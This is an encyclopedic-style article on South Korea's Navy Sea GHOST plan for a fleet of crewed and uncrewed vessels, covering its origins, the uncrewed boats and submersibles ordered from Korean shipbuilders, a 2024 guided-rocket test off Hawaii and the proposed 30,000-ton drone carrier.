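# Navy Sea GHOST: South Korea's plan for a navy of crewed and uncrewed vessels

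## The concept and its origins, 2018 to 2022

Navy Sea GHOST is the Republic of Korea Navy's concept for a fleet in which crewed ships fight alongside uncrewed boats, submersibles and aircraft, under a command system that uses artificial intelligence (AI). GHOST stands for "Guardian Harmonized with Operating manned Systems and Technology based unmanned systems". Admiral Lee Jong-ho, then Chief of Naval Operations, announced the concept on 11 November 2022, according to Naval News' *South Korea Reveals New ‘Navy Sea GHOST’ concept*. The concept described how the navy intended to fight, but most of the vessels, contracts and money needed to carry it out were not yet in place.

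Four public bodies recur in this history. The Ministry of National Defense (MND) sets South Korea's defence policy and requests its budget. The navy works out which vessels it needs, then crews and operates them. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) buys weapons for all the armed forces, and the Agency for Defense Development (ADD) is the state laboratory for military technology.

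An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is an uncrewed boat or ship under remote or autonomous control. An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) is an uncrewed submersible, and an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) is a drone aircraft. In manned-unmanned teaming, crewed ships or aircraft and uncrewed vehicles share one mission, one data network and one chain of command. *미래 해양전에 부합한 AI 기반 해군 유무인 복합전투체계 발전방안 연구*, Park Hyun-soo's master's thesis at Hansung University on AI-based naval teaming, gives the reasoning for this arrangement (박, 2026). People supply judgement and deal with the unexpected, while machines supply speed and endurance and can enter water too dangerous for a crew. The crewed ship therefore stays well back, where it commands and gives fire support, and sends the uncrewed vehicles close to the enemy.

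### From a naval task force to a ministry plan

The navy had flown drones from a ship since 2003, when it bought three American Shadow-400 aircraft for an intelligence vessel. Nearly two decades later, Bae (2022) of the Korea National Defense University complained in *A Study on the Operational Concept of K-Ghost Fleet and Force Development* that the navy still treated uncrewed craft as extensions of a ship's own sensors and weapons, or used them as gunnery targets and hull inspectors.

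In February 2018 the navy formed a task force to study seven areas related to operating uncrewed systems, according to Naval News, which does not list them. Naval News also describes the concept as the product of "over two years of research", and Naval Today's *DSME starts South Korea’s new unmanned ‘Navy Sea GHOST’ project* repeats both statements almost word for word. But the announcement came four years and nine months after the task force was formed. The shorter figure most likely covers work on the concept itself, which would then have begun around 2020, after the task force had surveyed the field. Neither outlet explains the figure, so 2018 is the safer date for the start of the whole effort.

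In 2021 the MND set out to coordinate the separate efforts of the army, navy and air force. On 28 July the defence minister, Seo Wook, chaired a video conference of senior commanders at which the ministry decided to obtain AI-based uncrewed combat systems early, as Yang reported in *Introduction of AI Unmanned Systems... Gradual Organizational Restructuring*. The navy's chief and officials from DAPA and ADD attended. The ministry set up a Defense Science and Technology Committee under the minister as the highest decision-making body in its field. It also made its Defense Reform Office responsible for getting AI, drones and robots into use quickly, and renamed several senior posts to match. These organisational changes did not directly produce any vessels.

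In 2022, the new government of President Yoon Suk-yeol made this work part of a larger reform plan, *Defense Innovation 4.0*. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense says the "4.0" refers both to the technologies of the "fourth industrial revolution", such as AI and robotics, and to the plan's place as the fourth in a series of defence reforms that began in the 1980s. Some English reports, including Naval News's, call the plan "Defense Revolution 4.0" or a similar name.

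South Korea's Ministry of National Defense explained its dissatisfaction with the previous reform in a Korean-language paper, *국방혁신 4.0*. That reform, under way since 2006, aimed to reduce the standing forces to 500,000 by 2022. The ministry judged that it had made a heavy military somewhat lighter but had done much less to replace troop numbers with advanced weapons. The new plan covered five fields: research and procurement, the technological base, strategy and operational concepts, the structure and running of the forces, and advanced weapons, including manned-unmanned combat systems.

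### Pilot units and the choice of mine clearance

On 22 July 2022 the new defence minister, Lee Jong-seop, briefed Yoon on how the services would begin. Each was to have a pilot unit along the lines of the army's existing "Tiger" brigade, according to Yang, in *Establishment of Military Forces Equipped with Manned and Unmanned Systems*. The air force's 20th Fighter Wing would explore flying crewed aircraft together with stealth drones. The 1st Marine Division would combine amphibious assault vehicles with obstacle-clearing robots. The navy's 5th Flotilla would try out combined mine clearance. (The English version of the article has "5th Fleet", a slip in translation, since the navy had only three fleets.)

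The same briefing contained a three-stage plan for military AI. In the first stage, initial autonomy, AI would merge video from many sources and then help watch the coast and the line of guard posts facing North Korea. The second stage, semi-autonomy, would bring in manned-unmanned combat systems. The third, full autonomy, would join everything in a "hyper-connected" combat system. The ministry also planned to set up a Defense AI Center under a civilian director by 2024 and to train about 1,000 specialists within five years.

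According to Yang's *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*, Lee gave more detail at a meeting on the reform on 10 August. The 5th Flotilla was to pair its minehunters with autonomous mine-detection systems to test whether they could clear mines together. The ministry hoped to learn from such trials what equipment and infrastructure the services needed and how to organise a mixed unit, before extending the idea to other formations.

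Mine clearance was a sensible place to start. The work is slow and dangerous, and the flotilla's minehunters already carried an uncrewed mine-disposal vehicle alongside their explosives specialists. Mines also do not manoeuvre or return fire, so clearing them is much easier to automate than combat between warships.

### The announcement

At a parliamentary audit on 21 October 2022, three weeks before it named the concept, the navy proposed to cut its three fleets to two by the 2040s and to create a Maritime Unmanned Forces Command with separate flotillas for surface, underwater and air vehicles. According to Yang (2022), in *[2022 National Audit] Marine Corps Independence... Promotion of '4-Army System'*, the navy planned to form a development squadron first, surface and aircraft squadrons in the medium term, and the full command last.

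Uncrewed systems made up about 1% of the navy's assets in 2022, and Naval News' *ROK Navy Announces Major Reorganization* (2022) reports targets of 9% by the mid-2020s, 28% by the mid-2030s and 45% in the 2040s. These figures are hard to interpret because a count of assets can give a small drone the same weight as a destroyer. A navy could reach 45% and still depend on crewed ships for nearly all its firepower.

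Lee Jong-ho then presented Navy Sea GHOST at the navy's 77th anniversary ceremony on 11 November 2022 and called it a "game changer". Some later accounts wrongly date the launch to 2023. Shephard's *South Korea pushes forward on unmanned surface vessel development for future fleet* also gives November 2022. The confusion may have arisen when a shipbuilder began the first design study under the concept, because Naval Today described that study as the start of "a new operational concept".

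Little of the force existed on the day. Visitors could see a mine-disposal vehicle, a remotely operated vehicle and an Austrian-made S-100 drone. A UUV for hunting submarines had been demonstrated in July, but it was meant for surveillance, and the navy said it now wanted UUVs that could fight. LIG Defense and Aerospace (then LIG Nex1) and Hanwha Systems were developing two more mine-warfare systems, one to find mines and one to destroy them. The navy expected to test them for the first time by 2027, aboard the minesweeper *Sohae*.

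### How the force should work

Anti-submarine warfare shows most clearly why a navy might want to divide work between crewed and uncrewed vessels. A ship can search for a submarine with active sonar, sending out a pulse of sound and listening for the echo, but the pulse also reveals the ship's position. Bae points out that if an uncrewed vehicle sends the pulse instead, the chance of detecting the submarine rises while the crewed ship stays hidden. Bae describes uncrewed vehicles moving ahead towards the expected threat to search, identify, track and give early warning. The crewed ship follows at a safer distance, directs the hunt and decides whether to attack. The navy's own division of work in 2022 was looser. USVs would conduct surveillance, UUVs would conduct both surveillance and combat, and UAVs would fly from ships for various tasks.

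For mine warfare, Park describes a crewed minehunter serving as the base for a mine-warfare USV, an autonomous submersible that searches for mines and an expendable device that destroys them. The crew can stay out of the minefield, and Park expects the job to take less time. In peacetime the team would keep harbour channels and shipping lanes open, and in war it would also clear the approaches to a landing beach.

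Both schemes depend on data links. The crewed ship has to receive radar, sonar and camera data from several vehicles, merge them into a single picture and send back orders. Otherwise, two vehicles may chase the same contact or collide. If a remotely controlled vehicle loses its link, its operator can no longer control it. The problem is worst underwater, where seawater absorbs radio waves so strongly that a UUV has to rely on slow acoustic signals. Park notes that this makes real-time control difficult. Even when every link works, information from underwater, the surface and the air arrives with different delays. The navy included stronger data links in the concept from the outset.

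Greater autonomy partly addresses the same difficulty, because a vehicle that can steer and search for itself needs fewer messages and fewer people. The simplest remote control requires one operator per vehicle, which saves lives but not much labour. Bae therefore proposed starting with one-to-one links, then moving to a mother ship that could control many vehicles at once, and replacing crewed ships only in the long term.

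The navy announced a progression from remote control to partial and then full autonomy. The Ministry of National Defense had its own versions, which overlapped with the navy's but did not match it exactly. On the ministry's web page, *Defense Innovation 4.0*, the first stage appears in English as "Remote control center". This is probably a mistranslation, because Park gives the Korean sequence as mainly remote control, then trials of semi-autonomous systems, then wider use of these systems and a shift to autonomy.

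| Stage | MND briefing to Yoon, July 2022 | MND web page | Navy, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | AI merges video and assists border and coastal surveillance | Mainly remote control | Remote control |
| Second | Semi-autonomous manned-unmanned combat systems | Trials of automation | Partial autonomy "in the near future" |
| Third | Fully autonomous, "hyper-connected" combat system | Wider semi-automation, then full automation | Full autonomy in the long term |

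The briefing to Yoon mostly listed uses for AI, whereas the other two describe how much a human operator does. A military could complete the briefing's first stage without putting any uncrewed boats to sea. None of the three included dates. Park cites a later government schedule, from 2025, with remote control up to that year, semi-autonomy from 2025 to 2027 and autonomy from 2028. That looks optimistic given Park's assessment that the navy's autonomy, systems integration and AI reliability were all still at an early stage.

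### Reasons given, and questions left open

The shortage of young men was the most pressing reason. South Korea fills much of its military by conscription, and its Ministry of National Defense counted 290,000 men aged 20 in 2021. It expected 244,000 in 2030, 227,000 in 2035 and 135,000 in 2040, with the steepest fall, of two fifths, between 2035 and 2040. Under the existing conscription system, the ministry forecast standing forces of 350,000 to 365,000 in 2040. They had numbered 690,000 in 2000, according to *AI 드론봇, 유·무인 복합군으로 미래 위협 막아야*, a brief by Yang Uk of the Asan Institute for Policy Studies (양, 2022).

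The change would affect the makeup of the navy's crews as well as their size. At the October audit, the navy said it planned to lower the share of conscripts among its personnel from 37.1% to 20% by the 2040s. Uncrewed vessels still need operators and mechanics, and these jobs suit career sailors better than conscripts, who soon leave. The navy gave only percentages, so its figures can't be used to calculate how many fewer people the new force would need.

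Bae writes that patrolling the waters near the Northern Limit Line, the disputed sea boundary with North Korea, takes up more crewed ships in peacetime than any other task. To the west, the median line with China runs for more than 1,000 kilometres, and Bae thinks crewed vessels cannot cover it as the number of sailors falls.

North Korea was the second reason. Bae expects that in a war many simple North Korean vessels would come south under the cover of missiles and coastal guns, with landing forces behind them. Cheap uncrewed boats could meet them at ranges where the navy would hesitate to risk a large ship. This could also reduce casualties, which the MND listed among the benefits of the whole reform. Bae adds that heavy losses can turn a democratic public against a war and that an enemy will exploit this. Bizhankook's *Navy Unveils 'Ghost Fleet' Unmanned Combat Vessels for the First Time*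 (2025) attributes the navy's turn to cheaper uncrewed vessels to difficulties with its plans for aircraft carriers and nuclear-powered submarines.

The US Navy was already well ahead in experiments. The Asia Business Daily's *[Military Story] Military Powers Rapidly Deploy Maritime Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Combat* dates the US Navy's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme to 2018. The programme launched an SM-6 missile during its trials, and the Pentagon handed the prototype vessels over to the fleet in March 2022. But Bae advised against copying the American model of medium and large vessels for distant oceans, since South Korea needed craft for short daily patrols close to home and could carry small ones on a mother ship.

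Lee's announcement did not settle that choice. According to Naval News, the navy gave no number of vessels, cost or date for the force as a whole; the only firm date was 2027, the deadline for the mine-warfare tests. The navy's concept picture included an unfamiliar warship that Naval News took to be a new design for the planned KDDX destroyer, but the navy would not comment on it. More than two years later, in February 2025, Bizhankook wrote that there had been no concrete vision of the uncrewed fleet until that month, when the navy showed designs for six types of vessel.

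## Boats, submersibles and their builders, 2022 to 2025

The navy awarded its first contract under the new name on 12 December 2022, a month after the ceremony. It hired Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering (DSME), a submarine builder, to produce a concept design for a combat UUV. Choi, in *Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering and Hanwha Begin Designing Combat Unmanned Underwater*, calls it the first design project for the navy's combined crewed and uncrewed force. Work began on 27 December, with Hanwha Systems, Hanwha Aerospace and the fuel-cell maker Bumhan Purecell as partners. The Hanwha group took over DSME in 2023 and renamed it Hanwha Ocean.

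A concept design defines what a vessel should do and roughly how large it must be. Basic and detailed design must follow before a yard can build the vessel.

### Submersibles

DSME's study ended in December 2023 with a craft 25 metres long and 7 metres high, according to Bizhankook. A future submarine or underwater command vessel would carry it towards the enemy and release it to fire torpedoes at submarines or lay mines secretly in hostile waters. The craft is more than a quarter as long as South Korea's largest submarines, so the navy would probably have to design a carrier around it.

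ADD, the state laboratory, ordered a prototype extra-large UUV from Hanwha Systems for about 25 billion won, due by August 2027, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of Future Navy's Core 'Extra-Large Unmanned Underwater Vehicle'* reports. The order covers a modular hull that engineers can rearrange for different missions, equipment for autonomous operation and remote control, a payload for operating weapons, and masts for use underwater and at the surface. Hanwha Ocean will provide workshops and a stretch of sea free of traffic restrictions.

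ADD wants the prototype to prove technology for later submersibles that could watch distant waters or lay mines. Even if Hanwha delivers on time, the navy will need another development programme before it has a vessel it can use in war.

In June 2023, LIG Nex1, now LIG Defense and Aerospace, showed a model of a rival design at MADEX, the naval trade fair in Busan. The design was for a submersible more than 16 metres long. Fuel cells would keep it at sea for over 30 days, and it would dive below 300 metres, according to Naval News' *LIG Nex1 MUM-T at MADEX 2023* (2023).

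Hanwha Ocean became preferred bidder for two more of the navy's concept designs, a reconnaissance UUV and a mine-warfare USV, the company confirmed to Naval News (*Hanwha showcases its unmanned systems at YIDEX 2024*, 2024). Both designs were complete by December 2024. The reconnaissance UUV is small enough for a destroyer to carry and would scout the water around it. The mine-warfare boat is 12 metres long and carries a mine-hunting sonar and disposal robots.

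### A landing exercise and two partnerships

In June 2023 the navy tried out the concept in a demonstration of an amphibious landing. It used six crewed ships, three crewed aircraft, three amphibious assault vehicles and special forces teams. About 30 uncrewed boats and aircraft worked with them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Military Powers Rapidly Deploy Maritime Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Combat*, which described the event as a sign that the combined force was "approaching reality".

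The demonstration used more than two uncrewed craft for every crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, which is an impressive ratio. But the numbers don't show how many people it took to control the 30 craft, or whether the craft shared data with the ships. A demonstration also follows a script, and includes radio jamming only if the organisers choose to include it.

Companies were meanwhile forming alliances. In December 2022, LIG Nex1, Hyundai Heavy Industries and others agreed to plan research together and share test facilities. On 18 October 2023, LIG Nex1 and the same shipbuilder, by then called HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, signed a memorandum with Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), which makes aircraft and simulators. Naval News reported the agreement in *KAI, HHI, LIG Nex1 to cooperate on ‘Navy Sea GHOST’* (2023), though the title overstates what the article describes. The memorandum ordered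 no vessels and mainly concerned crew training, joint marketing abroad and combat management systems, the software a crew uses to track targets and control weapons.

Still, the alliance made commercial sense. LIG Nex1 made electronics and weapons but needed a shipyard to build large vessels, while Hanwha could get hulls, electronics and weapons from its own group. LIG Nex1 and HD Hyundai were still working together in December 2025, when they and the shipbuilder HJ joined a state project to develop control software for the combat USV.

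### The companies' own boats

Both groups had started on small boats well before 2022. LIG Nex1 began its Haegum (Sea Sword) series in December 2015 under a DAPA-supported civil-military research programme. The first prototype was 8 metres long, displaced about 3 tonnes and had a stated top speed of 40 knots. The company showed it at sea in June 2019 (Kim, 2019, *LIG Nex1 advances Sea Sword USV development*).

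Later boats had different roles. Haegum-II can lower a remotely operated vehicle to look underwater, while Haegum-III carries a 12.7 mm machine gun and a launcher for guided rockets. Haegum-V is an 8-metre boat that LIG Nex1 first offered to the coast guard. By 2023 the navy was considering it for a planned command ship, according to Rahmat (2023) in *MADEX 2023*.

Hanwha Systems began work on Haeryeong in June 2021. The boat is 12 metres long, weighs 14 tonnes and can reach 40 knots. It runs on electric power when cruising and diesel at high speed. It carries a machine gun and five small submersibles that search for wrecks and missing people. Four have side-scan sonar, which uses sound to map the seabed, even in murky water. The fifth has synthetic aperture sonar, which produces sharper images. Kohad (2023) reports in *MADEX 2023* that Haeryeong can also direct a swarm of up to four smaller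 boats.

Haeryeong can run for 12 hours at 20 knots, which gives it a range of 240 nautical miles, or about 444 kilometres. If it has to return, it can go no further than 120 nautical miles out, and less if it spends time searching.

Direct radio control doesn't reach nearly that far, because the Earth's curve soon hides a small boat's antenna from the shore. The Asia Business Daily gives a limit of 50 kilometres, or 27 nautical miles, for direct control of a comparable Chinese boat, the Marine Lizard. At cruising speed Haeryeong would pass that limit in about 80 minutes, more than four and a half hours before it had to turn back. Another ship or a drone could relay the signal, but it would have to stay near the boat.

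Hanwha's answer is a link through Eutelsat OneWeb's low-orbit satellites. The Asia Business Daily's *"Ghost Fleet" to Be Deployed at Sea for the First Time* reported in May 2026 that the link could carry 100 megabits per second, enough for high-definition video, and that Hanwha expected to finish pilot operations that month. The company's claim that there were no security concerns is too strong for a boat meant to work near North Korea, since an enemy can try to jam a satellite signal as well as a direct one.

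### Six rockets off Hawaii

On 12 July 2024, an uncrewed boat fired six Korean guided rockets at a floating target off Hawaii, and all six hit. The rockets were LIG Nex1's Bigung, which the company sells abroad as Poniard. The test took place during Rim of the Pacific, a large multinational naval exercise.

In a live-fire exercise during RIMPAC 2024, the United States and South Korea tested an uncrewed boat from the American company Textron. The South Korean landing ship *Cheon Ja Bong* deployed the boat, which carried a launcher made by LIG Nex1. An uncrewed aircraft supplied targeting information and visual confirmation before the boat fired, then checked the damage, according to Wheeler (2024), in *US, ROK test unmanned vehicles in live fire exercise during RIMPAC 2024*.

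Bigung suits this arrangement because its infrared seeker tracks the target after launch, so the boat does not have to keep a laser on the target, which is difficult in fog or when several boats attack at once. Naval News' *South Korean Guided Rocket Test-Fired from USV at RIMPAC 2024* (2024) puts its price at a third of a Hellfire missile's. South Korea's marines had used a land-based version since 2016, intended for use against North Korean hovercraft.

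The result is good evidence that the rocket and launcher work, though six shots is a small sample. A rocket that hit only 61% of the time would still hit six out of six in about one in 20 such tests (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Such a low rate is unlikely, because Naval News reports perfect accuracy in several stages of the earlier American test programme, which began in 2019.

The firing is much weaker evidence about Korean boats, because the vessel that had to navigate, keep steady and respond to the order to fire was American. LIG's Haegum-III also has a Bigung launcher, and Money Today's *"It's a direct hit." All six shots landed precisely... The "Sea Sword,"* (2026) reports that it completed trials in waves of up to 2.5 metres. Those trials are evidence about seaworthiness, but to match the American vessel, a Korean boat would also have to fire accurately from a moving deck under its own control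 system.

The test was the last event in a US programme for evaluating foreign weapons. Before placing an order, the US Navy would still have had to state a requirement, find the money and agree a contract.

### The first boats on order

DAPA invited bids for the reconnaissance USV in July 2024, with a planned budget of 41.9 billion won. LIG Nex1 and Hanwha Systems competed. DAPA chose LIG Nex1 as preferred bidder in September and signed a contract with the company in December for 39.865 billion won. The Asia Business Daily's *'Unmanned Systems Leader' LIG Nex1 Signs Contract for Reconnaissance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* says the company will develop two 12-metre boats by 2027 to watch over forward naval bases and major ports and respond quickly to incidents there.

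That was about 27.3 million US dollars, according to Naval Today's *LIG Nex1 to work on South Korea’s reconnaissance USV project*. Naval News' *LIG Nex1 to Develop ROK Navy’s Reconnaissance USV* (2024) gives 274 million, which is about ten times too high. The money also pays for development, so dividing the sum by two would not give the price of a production boat. Hanwha did not win this contract, but it had won a project for a mine-warfare combat system the month before.

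LIG Nex1 showed the design in May 2025. It has a more advanced hull than Haegum-II, a remotely controlled gun, day and infrared cameras, a towed sonar and a military satellite link. The link addresses the problem of range, as Haeryeong's does. In September 2026 LIG was still promising delivery by 2027. It had also built a plant at Gumi with a large water tank for testing a boat's subsystems together.

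LIG says these will be the first South Korean USVs to reach the navy with a certificate of "combat suitability", a formal finding that a weapon meets the military's requirements. Hanwha makes a similar-sounding claim about Haeryeong, which The Asia Business Daily described in May 2026 as the first domestic USV to be evaluated for delivery to a government agency. The newspaper did not name the agency.

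Both claims can be true. Haeryeong was evaluated as a boat for search, rescue and coastal surveillance, and a public body can accept such a boat without declaring it fit for combat. LIG is aiming for a military certificate and then service in the navy. Hanwha may well deliver first, but that would not disprove LIG's claim to a "first". When the companies made their claims, neither was describing a completed delivery.

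### The combat USV

The reconnaissance boats will guard ports. The navy also wants a much larger vessel to fight near the Northern Limit Line, perhaps replacing its small crewed missile boats there. At a seminar in 2024, it discussed having crewed 800-tonne patrol ships command combat USVs of about 100 tonnes.

Its design was shown at Drone Show Korea in February 2025 in more than one size. Bizhankook gives lengths of 30 metres for the standard version and 38 metres for an extended version of 220 tonnes. Naval News' *New Combat USV Design Breaks Cover at Drone Show in South Korea* (2025) describes a plan for successive batches. Batch-I, at about 100 tonnes, would have a remotely controlled 20 mm gun and 130 mm guided rockets. Batch-II would add a launcher for swarms of attack drones. The extended version, which is the navy's eventual goal, combines features of both and also has anti-ship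 missiles, Bigung rockets and a compact radar that can search for and track several targets.

Bizhankook reports that the standard version has a multi-function radar, but Naval News lists only cameras, other optical sensors and a laser scanner for Batch-I. Without a search radar, the boat would rely heavily on other vessels to find distant targets, especially in fog, and a more expensive ship would have to stay close behind it.

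The navy intended software to navigate, track targets and aim, then wait for human approval before an attack. After approval, the vessel would carry out the attack itself. A person would still decide whether to fire, but on a target the software had already selected and tracked.

Bizhankook described the concept designs as complete, but on 22 April 2025 HD Hyundai Heavy Industries announced that it had won a contract for the combat USV's concept design. The February design was probably an earlier study. According to Naval News' *HD HHI wins concept design contract for ROK Navy’s Combat USV* (2025), the new study would set performance requirements, choose technologies and work out how to buy the vessel, finishing in December. The published outline was for a vessel 30 metres long and 6 metres wide, displacing over 100 tonnes and driven by two waterjets.

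Hanwha and LIG Nex1 presented rival designs at MADEX the following month. Shephard lists Hanwha's design as 35.46 metres long and 130 tonnes, with development scheduled for 2026 to 2030. The length agrees with The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Unveils "Combat Unmanned Surface Vessel" Model for the First Time* (2025), which describes a 3.5-metre mock-up at one-tenth scale. Rahmat (2025), in *MADEX 2025*, gives about 20 metres, which looks like a mistake. Hanwha's software would merge data from the boat and its mother ship, and one system could control several boats.

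LIG Nex1 puts more emphasis on interchangeable equipment in its Sea Sword-X. One set of modules would hunt submarines with towed sonar and listening buoys. Another would attack drones with microwaves, or with missiles and a laser. LIG was still showing the Sea Sword-X as a concept in Abu Dhabi in January 2026.

By July 2026, Hanwha was developing a 140-tonne combat USV alongside a 30-tonne test vessel. Rahmat (2026), in *Hanwha Systems launches 30-tonne USV*, puts their combined cost at about 70 billion won. In November 2026, HD Hyundai and its American partner Anduril launched a 600-ton autonomous vessel intended for the US Navy.

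In 2025, both Korean contenders also showed small boats for suicide attacks. The navy included AI-guided swarms of such boats in the plan it presented to the National Assembly in October 2026, according to Park Su-chan (2026) in *드론 항모·신형 구축함 꿈꾸는 해군… 노후 전력 교체는 ‘난항’*. Park also reported doubts about whether the navy could afford the whole plan.

### The main craft in late 2026

The table gives the latest reported status of each craft. A "state contract" may pay only for a design.

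| Craft | Builder or designer | Size | Task | Customer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat UUV | Hanwha Ocean | 25 m | Torpedo attack, minelaying | Navy | State contract: concept design finished December 2023 |
| Extra-large UUV | Hanwha Systems, with Hanwha Ocean | Not published | Technology tests for surveillance and minelaying | ADD | State contract: prototype due August 2027 |
| Reconnaissance USV | LIG Defense and Aerospace | 12 m | Guarding bases and ports | DAPA, for the navy | State contract: two boats due by 2027 |
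| Haeryeong | Hanwha Systems | 12 m, 14 t | Search, rescue, coastal surveillance | Unnamed government agency | Company prototype: under evaluation in May 2026 |
| Haegum-III | LIG Defense and Aerospace | Not published | Armed patrol | None announced | Company prototype: sea trials completed |
| Haegum-V | LIG Defense and Aerospace | 8 m | Surveillance from a larger ship | None announced; navy interest in 2023 | Company prototype |
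| Combat USV, navy design | HD Hyundai Heavy Industries | 30 m, over 100 t | Reconnaissance and close combat | Navy | State contract: concept design due December 2025; control software in development |
| Combat USV, Hanwha design | Hanwha Systems and Hanwha Ocean | About 35 m, 130 to 140 t | Combat under a mother ship's control | Aimed at the navy | Display model in 2025; in company development by July 2026 |
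| Sea Sword-X | LIG Defense and Aerospace | Not published | Attacking ships, submarines and drones | Aimed at the navy and export buyers | Display model: on show in January 2026 |

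## The drone carrier and the ministry's AI plans, 2023 to 2026

Many of the craft the navy had studied or ordered by 2025 would need a larger ship to carry them to sea and direct them. The navy's plan for the biggest of these ships grew out of an older project for a light aircraft carrier that would operate the F-35B, an American stealth fighter that can take off from a short deck and land vertically.

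In October 2020 the navy told the National Assembly that it would commission the carrier by 2033 at a cost of 2 trillion won (Yang, 2020, *Officialization of 40,000-ton Light Aircraft Carrier*). The following year it defended the project by noting that its submarines and surface warships had 17% of the tonnage of China's and 39% of Japan's (Yang, *The Navy's Perspective on the Necessity of Light Aircraft Carriers*). The comparison supported building more ships, but it didn't show that one of them should be a carrier.

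### From fighters to drones

By June 2023 the navy was also interested in command ships for uncrewed vehicles. Rahmat reported from the MADEX fair that Hyundai Heavy Industries and Hanwha Ocean had each submitted a proposal. Hanwha proposed the Ghost Commander, a 16,000-tonne ship for uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles.

Both ideas remained under consideration for more than a year. In October 2024 the navy's chief told the Assembly that a policy study would settle the light carrier's future and that the navy also had to consider flying drones from it, according to Yang's *Will the Light Aircraft Carrier Project Be Relaunched?* The chief was answering a question from Ahn Gyu-back, an opposition member who became defence minister in 2025.

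The navy's new plan emerged in July 2025 at a seminar in the Assembly hosted by the lawmaker Yoo Yong-won. The navy wanted a battle group built around a drone carrier of about 30,000 tons, which it hoped to design and build within 11 years. It would also alter its two large amphibious ships, *Dokdo* and *Marado*, so that drones could take off from and land on them, as Naval News reported in *South Korea Plans MUM-T Fleet with Drone Carrier for ROK Navy*.

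Cost was a large part of the argument for the change. Forecast International's *South Korean Navy's Fleet Plans are the Wave of the Future* and The Defense Post both put the light carrier project at about 7 trillion won. By contrast, building the drone carrier would cost somewhere in the middle to upper 2 trillions, according to Asia Economy's *Navy to Pursue Acquisition of 30,000-Ton Drone Carrier by Late 2030s*. (Asia Economy is the Korean name of The Asia Business Daily.)

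The two sums probably don't cover the same things, so the large difference between them may not be the real saving. The navy's 2020 estimate for the light carrier was 2 trillion won, so much of the 7 trillion was presumably for fighters. The newer figure covers construction alone. On these numbers, the drone carrier would cost more to build than the navy expected the light carrier to cost in 2020, at least before adjusting for inflation, and any saving would have to come from buying drones instead of F-35Bs. That saving can't be estimated without a price for the drones.

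Forecast International also argues that cheap, replaceable uncrewed craft suit waters where missiles make large ships increasingly vulnerable. This supports the drones more than the carrier, because sinking the carrier would destroy both the craft still on board and the command post for those already in the air or water.

### What the ship would carry

The navy formally presented the plan on 23 October 2025, during an audit by the Assembly's defence committee. Asia Economy's *Navy to Acquire 30,000-Ton Korean-Style Manned-Unmanned Teaming Carrier* lists the ship's aircraft as combat, surveillance and attack drones, and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it. The ship would also carry transport and attack helicopters for the marines. A well dock, a floodable compartment at the stern, would let it launch landing craft and uncrewed boats for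 reconnaissance and mine clearance.

The navy intended the carrier, *Dokdo* and *Marado* to serve as command ships for three mobile task groups, one ship per group. There would be no spare, so whenever one went in for repairs, another ship would have to take over command of its group. The navy described the carrier as the core of a "kill web", a network in which any sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon.

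A year later the navy told the Assembly that the ship would be 270 metres long and 70 metres wide and would carry at least 20 uncrewed craft, including boats for swarm attacks and minelaying. The navy was also studying whether the ship could carry 20 or more crewed helicopters and landing craft, according to Guancha's *韩国计划大扩军，要建8000吨核潜艇和3万吨无人机航母* (2026), a Chinese account based on the Korean daily JoongAng Ilbo. If it did, about half the craft on the drone carrier would be crewed. The navy expects the ship to use personnel more efficiently, but a vessel this large, with helicopters and landing craft to operate, will still need many sailors.

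Hanwha Ocean had shown its own design, the Ghost Commander II, in May 2025. It looks much more like a conventional carrier than the 2023 model did. According to Naval News' *Hanwha Ocean shows new Ghost Commander II MUM-T ship*, the ship has an electromagnetic catapult on the main flight deck and a second runway for landing that has three arresting wires and another catapult. It also has six helicopter spots, vertical launch cells for missiles, and a well deck for landing craft and uncrewed vessels.

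| | Light carrier | Navy's drone carrier | Ghost Commander II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Navy plan, 2020 to 2021 | Navy plan, 2025 to 2026 | Hanwha Ocean concept, 2025 |
| Length and width | Not given | 270 m by 70 m | 240 m by 60 m |
| Displacement | 30,000 or 40,000 tons in different accounts | Over 30,000 tons, light load | 42,000 tonnes |
| Main aircraft | F-35B fighters | Drones and helicopters | Drones and helicopters |
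| Reported cost | 2 trillion won in 2020; later about 7 trillion for the project | Middle to upper 2 trillions, construction only | Not given |
| Planned service date | 2033 | Early 2040s | None |

Hanwha's design is shorter and narrower than the navy's but appears to be much heavier, probably because Hanwha's figure is for a fully loaded ship. The navy's figure is for light load, which excludes fuel, ammunition and cargo. The same difference may explain why reports on the light carrier gave both 30,000 and 40,000 tons.

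### The problem of landing

While Hanwha Ocean was displaying the Ghost Commander II, Steve Jeong, a retired vice admiral who runs the company's international warship business, told Naval News that few drones on the market could return to an aircraft carrier. He said some people rejected the concept for that reason. He called drone carriers "the way of the future, but not of the near future", and thought the navy should decide how it wanted to fight and which aircraft it needed before designing a ship.

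Jeong's opinion carries some weight because his company would like to sell the ship. A catapult can launch a drone, but to return, the drone has to find a moving deck, land on a short strip and stop. It needs either a hook and a strong undercarriage to catch an arresting wire or the ability to fly very slowly under control. Most military drones are based on designs for long runways ashore.

The navy's best-known trial tested the drone's take-off from a ship, but not its landing on one. On 12 November 2024 a Gray Eagle STOL, an American drone built for short take-offs and landings, took off from *Dokdo* and landed at Pohang, on the coast. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, nevertheless described the flight as proof that the drone could operate safely from many kinds of ship. Hanwha also has a commercial interest in the drone, since it plans to invest more than 203.5 million US dollars in production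 facilities for it and for drone engines.

In August 2026 the navy and ADD launched two attack drones from a ship to hit a moving target at sea. Both fell into the water just after launch, according to Edaily's *시속 500㎞ 국산 자폭드론, 발사 직후 바다로 '풍덩'* (2026). The navy said it would use the flight data to find the cause.

In its reports to the Assembly, the navy stresses that the carrier would widen surveillance, add striking power and reduce the risk to crews. It doesn't address Jeong's objection directly, though the mix of craft partly answers it. Loitering munitions and suicide boats never have to return, helicopters land vertically, and other boats can come back through the well dock. The objection still applies to the large surveillance and combat drones, which would have to fill the F-35B's role. Without them, the ship would be closer to a bigger *Dokdo*.

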